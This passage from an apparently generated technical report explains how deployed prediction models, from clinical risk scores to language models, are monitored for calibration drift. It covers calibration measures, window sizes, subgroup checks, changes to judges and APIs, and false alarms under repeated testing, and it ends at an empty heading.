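# Monitoring deployed models over time: calibration error, tail metrics, and the thresholds that trigger retraining or human review

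## Why a model that passed its tests still has to be watched

A predictive model is a rule that developers fit to past cases and then use to estimate something unknown about a new one. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient will survive an operation. The known facts about a case are its features, and the estimate is the prediction. The label is the true outcome, which people usually learn later and use to judge the prediction. Many models give a probability forecast, such as an 8% risk of death, instead of a yes or no.

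Before launch, developers normally test a model once on a fixed set of cases whose labels they already have. This one-off validation measures performance on past cases, but the model is then used on new ones. Continuous monitoring means measuring the model repeatedly on the cases it handles in use, with the option to act after each measurement.

### Ranking and calibration

A model can lose either discrimination or calibration while keeping the other. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to patients who go on to have the event than to patients who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which events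 occur, so that among patients with a forecast of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the event. Halving every forecast would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

A model can rank patients well but overestimate their risk, which affects who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional intervention threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

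Poor calibration is acceptable in some uses. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) points out that the order of the patients matters most in emergency triage, while the predicted risk itself matters most in managing cardiovascular risk.

### Two long records

EuroSCORE is a formula for predicting a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6% and 2.8% died. Predicted deaths had risen from about 1.4 times the observed number to about 2.7 times. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model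 ranks patients by risk, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the worsening calibration.

Forecasts rose because patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Deaths fell because surgical technique and the care around operations improved, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. The formula was fixed, so it could account for patients' greater age but not for better surgery. The gap kept growing after 2011, at least among older patients. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a national series from 2002 to 2016, in which the mean forecast for people in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

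A replacement, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012. It looked well calibrated in its developers' own validation data, with 1.06 observed deaths for every one predicted. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tracked it through 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. The quarterly ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, though the c-statistic never fell below 0.82. More than a third of the patients had at least one missing value, which was filled in statistically, so the exact ratios should be read with some caution. The pattern differs from the British and Irish one because the Dutch predictions were too high from the start and stayed too high. That is poor local fit rather than calibration drift, in which a model loses over time the calibration it once had.

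Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict the risk of kidney injury during a hospital stay. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with c-statistics around 0.75, but came to overestimate risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models, while it stayed small and stable in the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and the neural network. Since every model was tested on the same patients, the method of building the model must have accounted for some of the difference. However, one outcome in one hospital system is too little evidence to show that machine learning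 models stay calibrated better in general.

### What changes, and when the change does harm

Distribution shift is a change in the cases a model receives or in how their features relate to outcomes. Suppose a model uses the weather to predict whether a train will run late. A harsh winter brings more snowy days, but trains are as likely to be late on a snowy day as before. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Concept shift is a change in that relation, as when the railway installs heated switches and snow, though as common as before, no longer delays trains.

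In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases that have it look the same. During flu season, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu still causes the same fever and cough. Measurement can also shift. If a clinic buys a thermometer that reads half a degree high, the model starts receiving fever readings for some patients who don't have a fever.

Real changes seldom fall into such neat categories. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of an epidemic, in which a disease becomes more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter its symptoms. Changes in how data are measured can also matter far more than developers expect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model that predicted hip fracture from X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. This dropped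 to 0.67 when fracture and non-fracture cases were matched on age, weight and similar patient variables, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they were also matched on hospital variables such as the make of scanner. The performance of such a model could change when a hospital buys new equipment.

Label shift is the clearest case of a model losing calibration while still ranking patients just as well. In an invented example, 80% of people with flu have a fever, and so do 10% of people without it. When 10% of patients have flu, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. When 40% have flu, that chance rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. A model that still gives 47% is then 37 percentage points too low, but its AUC does not change because feverish patients still rank above the rest.

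Van Amsterdam turns this into a general rule about changes in the mix of patients. A diagnostic model predicts a cause (the disease) from its effects (symptoms). When the mix of patients changes, so does the frequency of the disease, which worsens the model's calibration but not its ranking of patients. A prognostic model predicts a later outcome from causes such as age and cholesterol. When the mix changes, the distribution of these causes changes, so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its ranking ability changes because a more uniform group of patients is harder to rank. Van Amsterdam tested the rule on 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models. Changes in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the rule. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so the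 part of the rule about calibration went untested.

EuroSCORE is a prognostic model, and under this rule, older patients alone should not make a well-calibrated prognostic model miscalibrated. The widening gap therefore points to concept shift, meaning that a patient with given features had become less likely to die. This inference is not certain, because EuroSCORE's predicted risks were already too high in 2001 and the rule covers only models that start out well calibrated.

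Other shifts do no damage. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the classes are so far apart that a model that separated them before the shift still does. In Dutch heart surgery, planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total, but van Dijk and colleagues found no substantial effect on EuroSCORE II's performance.

An alarm that goes off at every difference in the data would waste a lot of time. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, points out that a statistical distance between old and new data has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a change that hurts predictions from one that does not. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose calling a shift harmful when the model's error, on a measure the user chooses, exceeds its launch level by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring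 of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines harm as an excessive loss of performance relative to a nominal level.

Whether monitoring detects a decline can depend on the measure used. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million veterans for their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant drift in that score from 2016 to 2018, then a clear change with the COVID-19 pandemic. Overall accuracy stayed stable throughout, as did AUC, which measures how well the score ranks veterans by risk. Yet among veterans the score placed in the top tenth, the share who had the event fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, which meant about 18,288 more false positives. Most of that fall came from the event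 becoming rarer. Its rate dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the top tenth still held the same share of veterans. Scaling 18.3% down in proportion gives a little over 14%.

### What a launch test establishes

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that prediction models are "never truly validated" for three reasons: patients differ from place to place, people measure the same things differently, and both change over time. Their evidence on place is strong. A model of COVID-19 deaths, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average c-statistic of 0.77. For a new group, the c-statistic could plausibly range from 0.63 to 0.87, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital could therefore have learned very little from one favorable study elsewhere about how well the model would work for its own patients.

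No amount of past evidence guarantees a model's future performance. This is close to a truism, but it needs stating because of how people use the word "validation". According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, the term is ill defined, and readers may wrongly take a validated model to be one approved for clinical use. *From bedside to bench* holds that no tool can ever count as fully validated and that testing must be repeated as populations and care change.

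*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that a test should estimate how a model performs in the population and setting where people intend to use it. A hospital that tests a model on its own recent patients, with its own scanners and definitions, has largely dealt with differences of place and measurement, and can fairly say that the model works there. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* adds that each good result in a different setting makes the model more likely to be useful in untested settings. Van Calster and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend a local test before launch and agree that a precise, well-calibrated result shows the forecasts were appropriate in the context of that study.

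Only the argument from time holds up, because no test before launch can include the patients of five years later. Decay isn't inevitable, and the veterans' risk score held steady until the pandemic, but nobody can tell from a launch test how long a model will last.

The test establishes how well the model performed for one population, in one period, under one way of measuring, with a margin of error that depends on the sample. For the sample size, Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. A test on fresh cases also exposes overfitting, where a model has captured noise in its development data, and provides the baseline for later comparisons.

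### From one test to a running watch

Monitoring is harder than repeating the launch test on a schedule. For a launch test, the analyst can wait until the fixed sample is large enough, but monitoring data keeps arriving, so someone has to decide how much of it to pool for each check. Van Dijk and colleagues divided the Dutch operations into three-month blocks so that each would contain roughly 100 deaths. Monthly blocks would have shown changes sooner, but the results would have been much noisier.

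A launch test also ends in one decision, whether to deploy, whereas monitoring allows a decision at every check, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. The launch team already has the outcome labels, but the veterans' health service must wait 90 days to learn whether a forecast came true, and a ten-year cardiovascular forecast takes ten years to verify.

Finally, the population a model is used on keeps changing, unlike the known population it was tested on. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the mismatch can even predate launch. If an outcome grew steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model fitted to those years reflects how common it was around the middle of that period, so the model is already out of date at launch.

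Jenkins and colleagues want to replace the one-time test with a feedback loop. The model's operators measure its performance on recent cases, for instance by expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates over groups of similar predictions. They compare the result with the launch baseline and the tolerance they fixed beforehand. A result that crosses the trigger threshold sets off an alarm. The operators then diagnose the cause, because a faulty data feed and a real fall in the death rate can both make the model overestimate deaths but need different remedies.

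Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts the output probabilities without changing the model, for small and frequent shifts, and retraining on newer data for large and lasting ones. Sometimes the model should be left as it is. Jenkins and colleagues note, for instance, that an audit comparing hospitals needs a fixed standard. They call the time between a change in the data and the reaction to it "data-action latency". This can be long, as with EuroSCORE II, which arrived some 13 years after the original. After any change, measurement starts again because the model may now be a different one.

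## Measuring calibration error on a live stream

A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was right. If a model gives a patient an 8% risk of death and the patient dies, the forecast may still have been right. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a monitoring team has to group cases into a window, such as the last 1,000 patients or the last three months, and compare the forecasts with the labels. The result depends on the calibration measure, the length of the window and, more than most people expect, the number of cases in it.

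### The measures and what each one misses

In the formulas below, p is a forecast, y is its label (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and n is the number of cases in the window.

Calibration-in-the-large is the average forecast minus the event rate:

mean(p) − mean(y)

A result of +0.03 means that the model overestimates risk by three percentage points on average. Statisticians also measure this in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). They fit the equation

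logit P(y = 1) = a + logit(p)

to the window and estimate the intercept a, which is 0 for a well-calibrated model. On this scale overestimation gives a negative number, which is the convention Van Calster and colleagues follow. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a positive intercept as overestimation, so a team that sets a limit on one side only should check which way its software counts.

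The calibration slope measures whether forecasts are too spread out or too bunched together. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines it as b in the equation

logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, give the example of a model that forecasts nearly 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the event, and nearly 0% for a group in which 25% do.

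Expected calibration error does not assume any such equation. Its groups of similar forecasts are bins, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and each bin b counts in proportion to its number of cases n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean forecast in b − event rate in b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and label:

Brier = mean((p − y)²)

Lower is better, and the score rewards good ranking as well as good calibration. The classical way to separate the two, from 1973, is

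Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration, using the ECE formula with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution measures how far the event rates in the bins differ from the overall rate, so it grows as the model gets better at separating patients. Uncertainty is the overall event rate times one minus that rate, and does not depend on the model. The split is exact when all the forecasts within each bin are equal. Otherwise the choice of bins can distort the reliability term, though *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that this matters less in larger datasets. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) use an algorithm that chooses the bins so that the event rate never falls as the forecast rises.

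The table gives the readings for four invented models, with so many cases that chance has no effect. The event happens to 20% of the low-risk half of the patients and 80% of the high-risk half. All four models rank the patients equally well.

| Invented model | Forecasts for the low-risk and high-risk halves | Calibration-in-the-large | Slope | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% and 80% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.160 |
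| Too extreme | 10% and 90% | 0 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| Odds doubled | 33% and 89% | +0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.173 |
| Opposite errors in two groups | 20% and 80% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.160 |

The "too extreme" model underestimates risk for half of the patients and overestimates it for the other half, so its average forecast is perfect and only the slope and ECE show the error. The "odds doubled" model has a perfect slope although every forecast is too high. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, warn that the slope is not necessarily a measure of calibration, yet 30 of the 40 papers they checked explicitly treated it as one. A model can have a good intercept and a good slope and still be miscalibrated, because its calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal and back again.

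In the last row, patients are split equally between groups A and B. The event is 10 percentage points less common than forecast in group A and 10 points more common in group B. These errors cancel within every bin, so every measure in the table is the same as for the calibrated model. Only calculating the measures separately for each group would reveal the problem.

ECE is also unsigned, so it doesn't distinguish overestimation from underestimation. An ECE of 0.02 can mean a two-point error for every patient, or a 40-point error for one patient in twenty and none for the rest. Some analysts therefore also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, but that gap often comes from the bin with the fewest cases, which makes it very noisy.

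The Brier score can improve while a model's calibration gets worse. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk and the event rate falls from 10% to 5%. The forecasts are now twice the actual rate, but the Brier score improves from 0.090 to 0.050. The reliability term worsens by 0.0025, while the uncertainty term falls by 0.0425 because the event is rarer. A team monitoring the Brier score should therefore plot its components separately.

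Numerical forecasts need a different check. A model that predicts how long an operation will take can give a whole distribution instead of one number. The probability integral transform is

u = F(y)

where F(y) is the probability the model gave to a value of y or less. If the operation takes 95 minutes and the model had given an 80% chance to 95 minutes or less, u is 0.8. For a calibrated model, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends the forecasts were too narrow, if they pile up in the middle the forecasts were too wide, and if they lean to one side the forecasts were too high or too low. This check also misses errors that cancel across groups. A model that gave every patient the hospital's historical distribution would pass it without distinguishing a hernia repair from a transplant. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) offers finer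 checks, with separate calibration plots for a chosen threshold, for the mean and for a quantile.

### Choosing the window

An invented example illustrates the trade-off that van Dijk and colleagues faced between noisy short windows and slow long ones. A clinic sees 20 patients a day, and the event rate drops overnight from 10% to 5% while the forecasts stay at 10%, so the real gap is five points. A window of 100 patients covers five days, but its event rate has a standard error of about three points, so a well-calibrated model will quite often look three points off and occasionally six. A window of 1,000 patients cuts the standard error to about one point but takes 50 days to fill. Twenty-five days after the change, half the patients in that window still date from before it, so the measured gap is only about 2.5 points.

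No single window length suits every model. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, on patients hospitalized with COVID-19, uses a sliding window of 2,000 patients, chosen by weighing sample-size formulas against the speed of change. For a full calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If 2% of patients have the event, reaching that minimum takes 10,000 patients. For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

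A window can also adapt to the data. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Adwin, a method that lengthens the window while errors are steady and drops older cases once newer ones look different. Other software has no window and gradually reduces the weight of old cases. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) mentions a package whose default weighting factor is 0.9999. If that factor applies once per case, the memory is about 10,000 cases long, which a bank could see in a day and a surgical unit in several years.

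Seasonal variation complicates the choice of window. One of Davis and colleagues' models predicted pneumonia after surgery, and its accuracy varied with the seasons even though the month of surgery was one of its inputs. A team using a three-month window should compare each winter with the previous winter, or it may mistake a seasonal change for drift.

### Why a perfect model has a positive ECE

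ECE is also inflated in small windows because it uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Chance variation gives even a perfectly calibrated model a nonzero expected ECE. For example, if such a model's forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 500 cases split into ten bins leave about 50 in each. In a bin around 50%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 0.071. The average size of a chance deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.056. In the lowest bin, where forecasts average 5%, the same calculation gives 0.025. Averaged over all ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.044. With 5,000 cases, the expected deviations shrink by a factor of √10, and the expected ECE is about 0.014.

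A fixed limit of 0.05 is therefore stricter for small windows than for large ones. In windows of 500 cases, this perfect model would exceed the limit roughly three times in ten. In windows of 5,000, it would almost never do so, and a model would need a real average error of nearly five percentage points to reach the limit. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025), a narrative review of disease-risk models, associates clinical benefit with an ECE of at most 0.03. The perfect model would fail that standard about nine times in ten at 500 cases. The ECE that arises by chance also depends on the forecasts. If they were all near 5%, it would be about 0.025 with ten equal bins of 50 cases.

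Small samples can also hide real calibration errors. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with evenly spread forecasts and allowed a 5% false alarm rate. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 cases they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. They also found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

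### Correcting for chance

One remedy is to estimate how much of the measured error is due to chance and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposed a debiased estimator that does this. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains that the estimator treats the event rate r in a bin of n_b cases as uncertain, with variance r(1 − r)/n_b, calculates how much that uncertainty inflates the average gap, and subtracts the excess. The 2019 paper describes the method as a heuristic when applied to ordinary ECE.

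Berta and colleagues avoid the inflation by using separate cases for fitting and scoring. They fit a correction curve g on four fifths of the window, which gives a better probability g(p) for each forecast p. On the remaining fifth they calculate

mean(sign(g(p) − p) × (y − p))

and repeat this until every fifth has had its turn. Where the curve indicates that forecasts are too low, labels above the forecast count as evidence of miscalibration and labels below it count against. If the curve has only fitted noise, the two cancel and the result is near zero. Only the direction of the correction matters, so a crude curve is often good enough.

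The test used 176 yes-or-no classifiers, with simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and score on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. The new method tends to underestimate instead, and its main version typically recovered 84% of the true error. That seems an acceptable trade-off for a monitor, since a reading well above zero is then hard to dismiss as estimation error. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, whereas ECE does not distinguish them.

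A formal test asks a different question, whether chance alone could explain the gaps. Franck and colleagues replace each forecast x with

g(x) = d·x^c / (d·x^c + (1 − x)^c)

where d shifts the odds and c stretches or compresses them. This is the slope equation in another form. They then test whether the data fit better with free values of d and c than with both fixed at 1, which would leave the forecasts unchanged. For a neural network that sorted 10,000 images into vehicles and animals, the best values were 0.89 and 0.17, and the test rejected calibration decisively. With those values, a score of 99% for "vehicle" corresponds to a probability of only about 66%.

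Van Calster and colleagues advise against the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which has little power to detect miscalibration and doesn't show its size or kind. Test results can also disagree with error estimates. *T-Cal* (2022) compared image classifiers and found no clear relation between their debiased error values and whether they passed a calibration test.

The most practical remedy for a live stream is to compare the model with a simulated, calibrated copy of itself. The team draws artificial labels from the actual forecasts in the window, so that a forecast of 8% produces an event 8% of the time. It then calculates the ECE, repeats the process a thousand times, and checks where the real ECE falls among the simulated ones. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows a graphical equivalent, a band around the diagonal of a calibration plot that marks how far a calibrated model's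 curve could deviate from it by chance. In the example above, 95% of simulated values would lie below about 0.06 with 500 cases and below about 0.02 with 5,000, so the limit tightens as the number of cases grows.

However, with a million cases, even a harmless error of a tenth of a percentage point can exceed the 95% limit from the simulations. The comparison shows that an error is real, but not whether it exceeds the tolerance. The limit also applies only to a single check, so repeated checks need the alarm rules in the next section.

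### Six models in two hospitals

Several of these problems appear together in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The study used about 190,000 cases from a community hospital in Nürtingen, Germany, and 181,000 from a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers trained six models, one at each hospital for each of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury, and calibrated them on data from the training years. They then applied the models to later years, 2018 to 2021 in Nürtingen and 2019 to 2021 in Bad Oeynhausen. Because they used old records, the study cannot show how doctors would have reacted to the predictions.

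Each model's ranking ability was stable, with AUC varying by no more than 0.014 between years and no statistically significant differences. Calibration was less stable. In Nürtingen, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher forecasts, while the curve for kidney injury did not. In Bad Oeynhausen, only the sepsis model's calibration shifted, and only slightly.

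Yearly ECE did not clearly rise for any of the six models. This is probably because only about 2% of patients in Nürtingen had sepsis or delirium, so high forecasts were rare and had little weight in the average. A team that tracked only ECE would probably have missed a shift that was visible in the plots.

The share of Nürtingen cases with a sepsis alert also rose, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis prevalence was 1.7% in both years. An alert required a forecast of only 2.67%, so a small rise in many low forecasts could cause this increase while hardly changing ECE. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the forecasts rose because patient records were getting longer. They found no significant change in net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones, so the drift may have done little harm.

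The cause of the calibration shift is uncertain. When the researchers reduced the size or event rate of the kidney injury data, no shift appeared, so scarce data alone does not explain it. They suspect the labels. Sepsis and delirium labels came from hospital discharge codes, and coding habits change, whereas kidney injury labels came from laboratory-based criteria. A monitor compares forecasts with recorded outcomes, so a change in how outcomes are recorded can trigger an alarm.

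### Calibration within subgroups

A team can easily find errors that cancel across groups if it knows which groups to check and has enough cases in each. Davis and colleagues looked for such errors in data from 1.74 million operations in US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured calibration by race and by sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Their main measure, the integrated calibration index, is similar to ECE but uses a smooth curve instead of bins.

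The calibration gap between Black and White patients was mostly stable. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap between them. The difference in accuracy between the sexes grew over the same years. Because a gap can narrow without any improvement, a report has to show each group's calibration as well as the gap between groups.

Even this dataset was too small for some groups. Women had about 3,700 operations a quarter. About 1% of all patients died, and women died less often than men, so a quarter would contain fewer than 40 deaths among women. Collecting the 200 deaths suggested for a calibration curve would therefore take more than a year. Native American and Alaska Native patients had about 290 operations a quarter, which would mean roughly three deaths, and the researchers left them out of the comparison by race.

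A team can use longer windows for small groups, but then it will discover drift in those groups later than in the majority. It can also report only the average gap for them, which needs fewer cases than a curve but still leaves them less protected than large groups.

### What calibration means for a language model

A hospital risk model outputs the probability of a clearly defined event, but a language model outputs text, so a team first has to decide what counts as its confidence. The team can use the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of text, but many commercial providers do not release them, and they may reflect how the answer is worded as much as whether it is true. The team can also ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree, which multiplies the cost of running the model. Or it can ask the model to state a probability, which works with any model,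 but the stated probability may partly depend on how the request is worded.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, took the last approach with 15 models, since superseded, and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Newer models were not always better: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. This matters to anyone who assumes that an upgrade will preserve calibration.

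The benchmark ranks calibration by the Brier score, which also depends on accuracy. Its baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random, always states 25% confidence and scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, but this is not in itself evidence of poor calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it also scores worse than the baseline, at 0.25.

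A model's stated confidence can be badly miscalibrated and still useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. They excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, almost equal to the difference between those two percentages, because the main errors were all overconfidence. Yet the AUC was 0.714, and the model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70.

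Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, but the selection of problems probably widened it. A model that picks the problems where its confidence is highest will tend to pick those where it is most overconfident, so the figure does not apply to problems that users choose. The event was also loosely defined, since the request referred to one or two focused sessions, while the attempt ran for almost three weeks with many copies of the model in parallel. An agent's probability of success means little without a stated budget of time and computing.

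### Who grades the answers

In the conjecture study, the proof checker Lean verified the answers. Most questions have no such checker, and human graders are too slow for a live stream, so teams often use a second language model as a judge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that these judges make mistakes even in mathematics and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

How much these mistakes distort measured calibration depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When 90% of answers are right, it accepts 87.5% of all answers, which is close to the true rate. When only 40% are right, it accepts 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 50%. A model that states 50% confidence in the second case looks perfectly calibrated but is overconfident by 10 points.

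If the judge's error rates are known, the calculation can be reversed to recover the true accuracy: (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct for such errors using a sample of human-graded answers, and widen the margin of error to allow for the sample's size. The correction is harder when the judge's mistakes are correlated with the model's confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that some automatic graders and some confidence measures both depend on answer length, which makes those confidence measures look better or worse than they are. After a human check of 450 answers, it concluded that language-model graders were the best of the automatic options.

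The judge can also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of hosted judges on the same student essays, and in all five comparisons the newer version was clearly stricter or more lenient than the older one. The direction varied even within one family of models. A sudden rise in measured overconfidence may therefore come from a stricter judge. A team can check for this by regularly having the judge grade a fixed set of answers that humans have already graded.

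### When the provider changes the model

Many organizations use a language model through a provider's servers and never hold a copy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider might make: training the model further, replacing it with a smaller one that imitates it, storing its parameters at lower precision to save money, or rewriting the hidden instructions that precede each request. The service's name may stay the same after any of these changes.

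*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 LLM APIs from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the API returned. The study found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the APIs. It used a strict threshold, counting a reading only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, but the changes remain unconfirmed. The checks also do not show whether calibration improved or worsened.

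After an unannounced model change, the window contains answers from two models, whose errors can cancel just as they do between groups of patients. The team should record the version and date with every forecast and test the service every day on a fixed set of questions with known answers. This lets the team detect a change without waiting for labels from real use, though only for the kinds of question in the set. Once a change is confirmed, the window has to restart from zero because the earlier answers are no longer evidence about the current model. Until the window fills, ECE will be high by chance alone, so the team needs to use the limit for a small window.

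## Raising an alarm when a metric is checked again and again

A limit that a calibrated model exceeds only 5% of the time suits a single check. A team that monitors a model for years makes hundreds of checks and needs a rule that accounts for all of them.

### Why an ordinary test fails

Suppose a team tests each day's cases at the 5% level and the model never changes. The chance of getting through 20 days without a false alarm is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Over 100 days it is 99.4%.

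This calculation assumes that every check uses new cases. Many teams instead recalculate a metric on all the cases so far, so successive results share data and tend to agree. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies that compared two groups with no real difference and tested the accumulating data 100 times. An ordinary 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. That is lower than the 99.4% expected when every check uses new cases, but still more than seven times the intended rate, and it rises with further checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that in theory it reaches 100% if the data keep coming. Sliding windows fall between these two situations because only nearby windows share patients.

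Confidence intervals have the same problem. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied models that predict which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. In simulations where the calibration slope never changed, Xu calculated an ordinary 95% interval for the slope every month. In the final month, 94% to 96% of the intervals contained the true slope. But the intervals contained it in all 36 months in only 14% to 18% of runs, close to the 16% expected if the months were independent (0.95^36).

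The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% false alarm rate equally among the looks, which allows each of 36 looks a rate of 0.14%. This worked in Xu's simulations, but it made the monthly intervals 50% to 70% wider, and a team has to know the number of looks in advance. If monitoring has no end date, the team can give look number t a share of 5% / (t(t + 1)), because these shares add up to 5% over an endless series, but the later tests become extremely strict. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that such corrections are also stricter than necessary on accumulating data, because they ignore the overlap between checks.

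Thresholds common in the industry can raise false alarms even more often than uncorrected tests. Xu simulated 144 months in which the mix of loans varied in cycles but the relation between forecasts and outcomes stayed the same. With these thresholds, a control chart of AUC raised an alarm in at least 99.75% of runs, and the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of forecasts has moved, did so in every run.

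### Run length and detection delay

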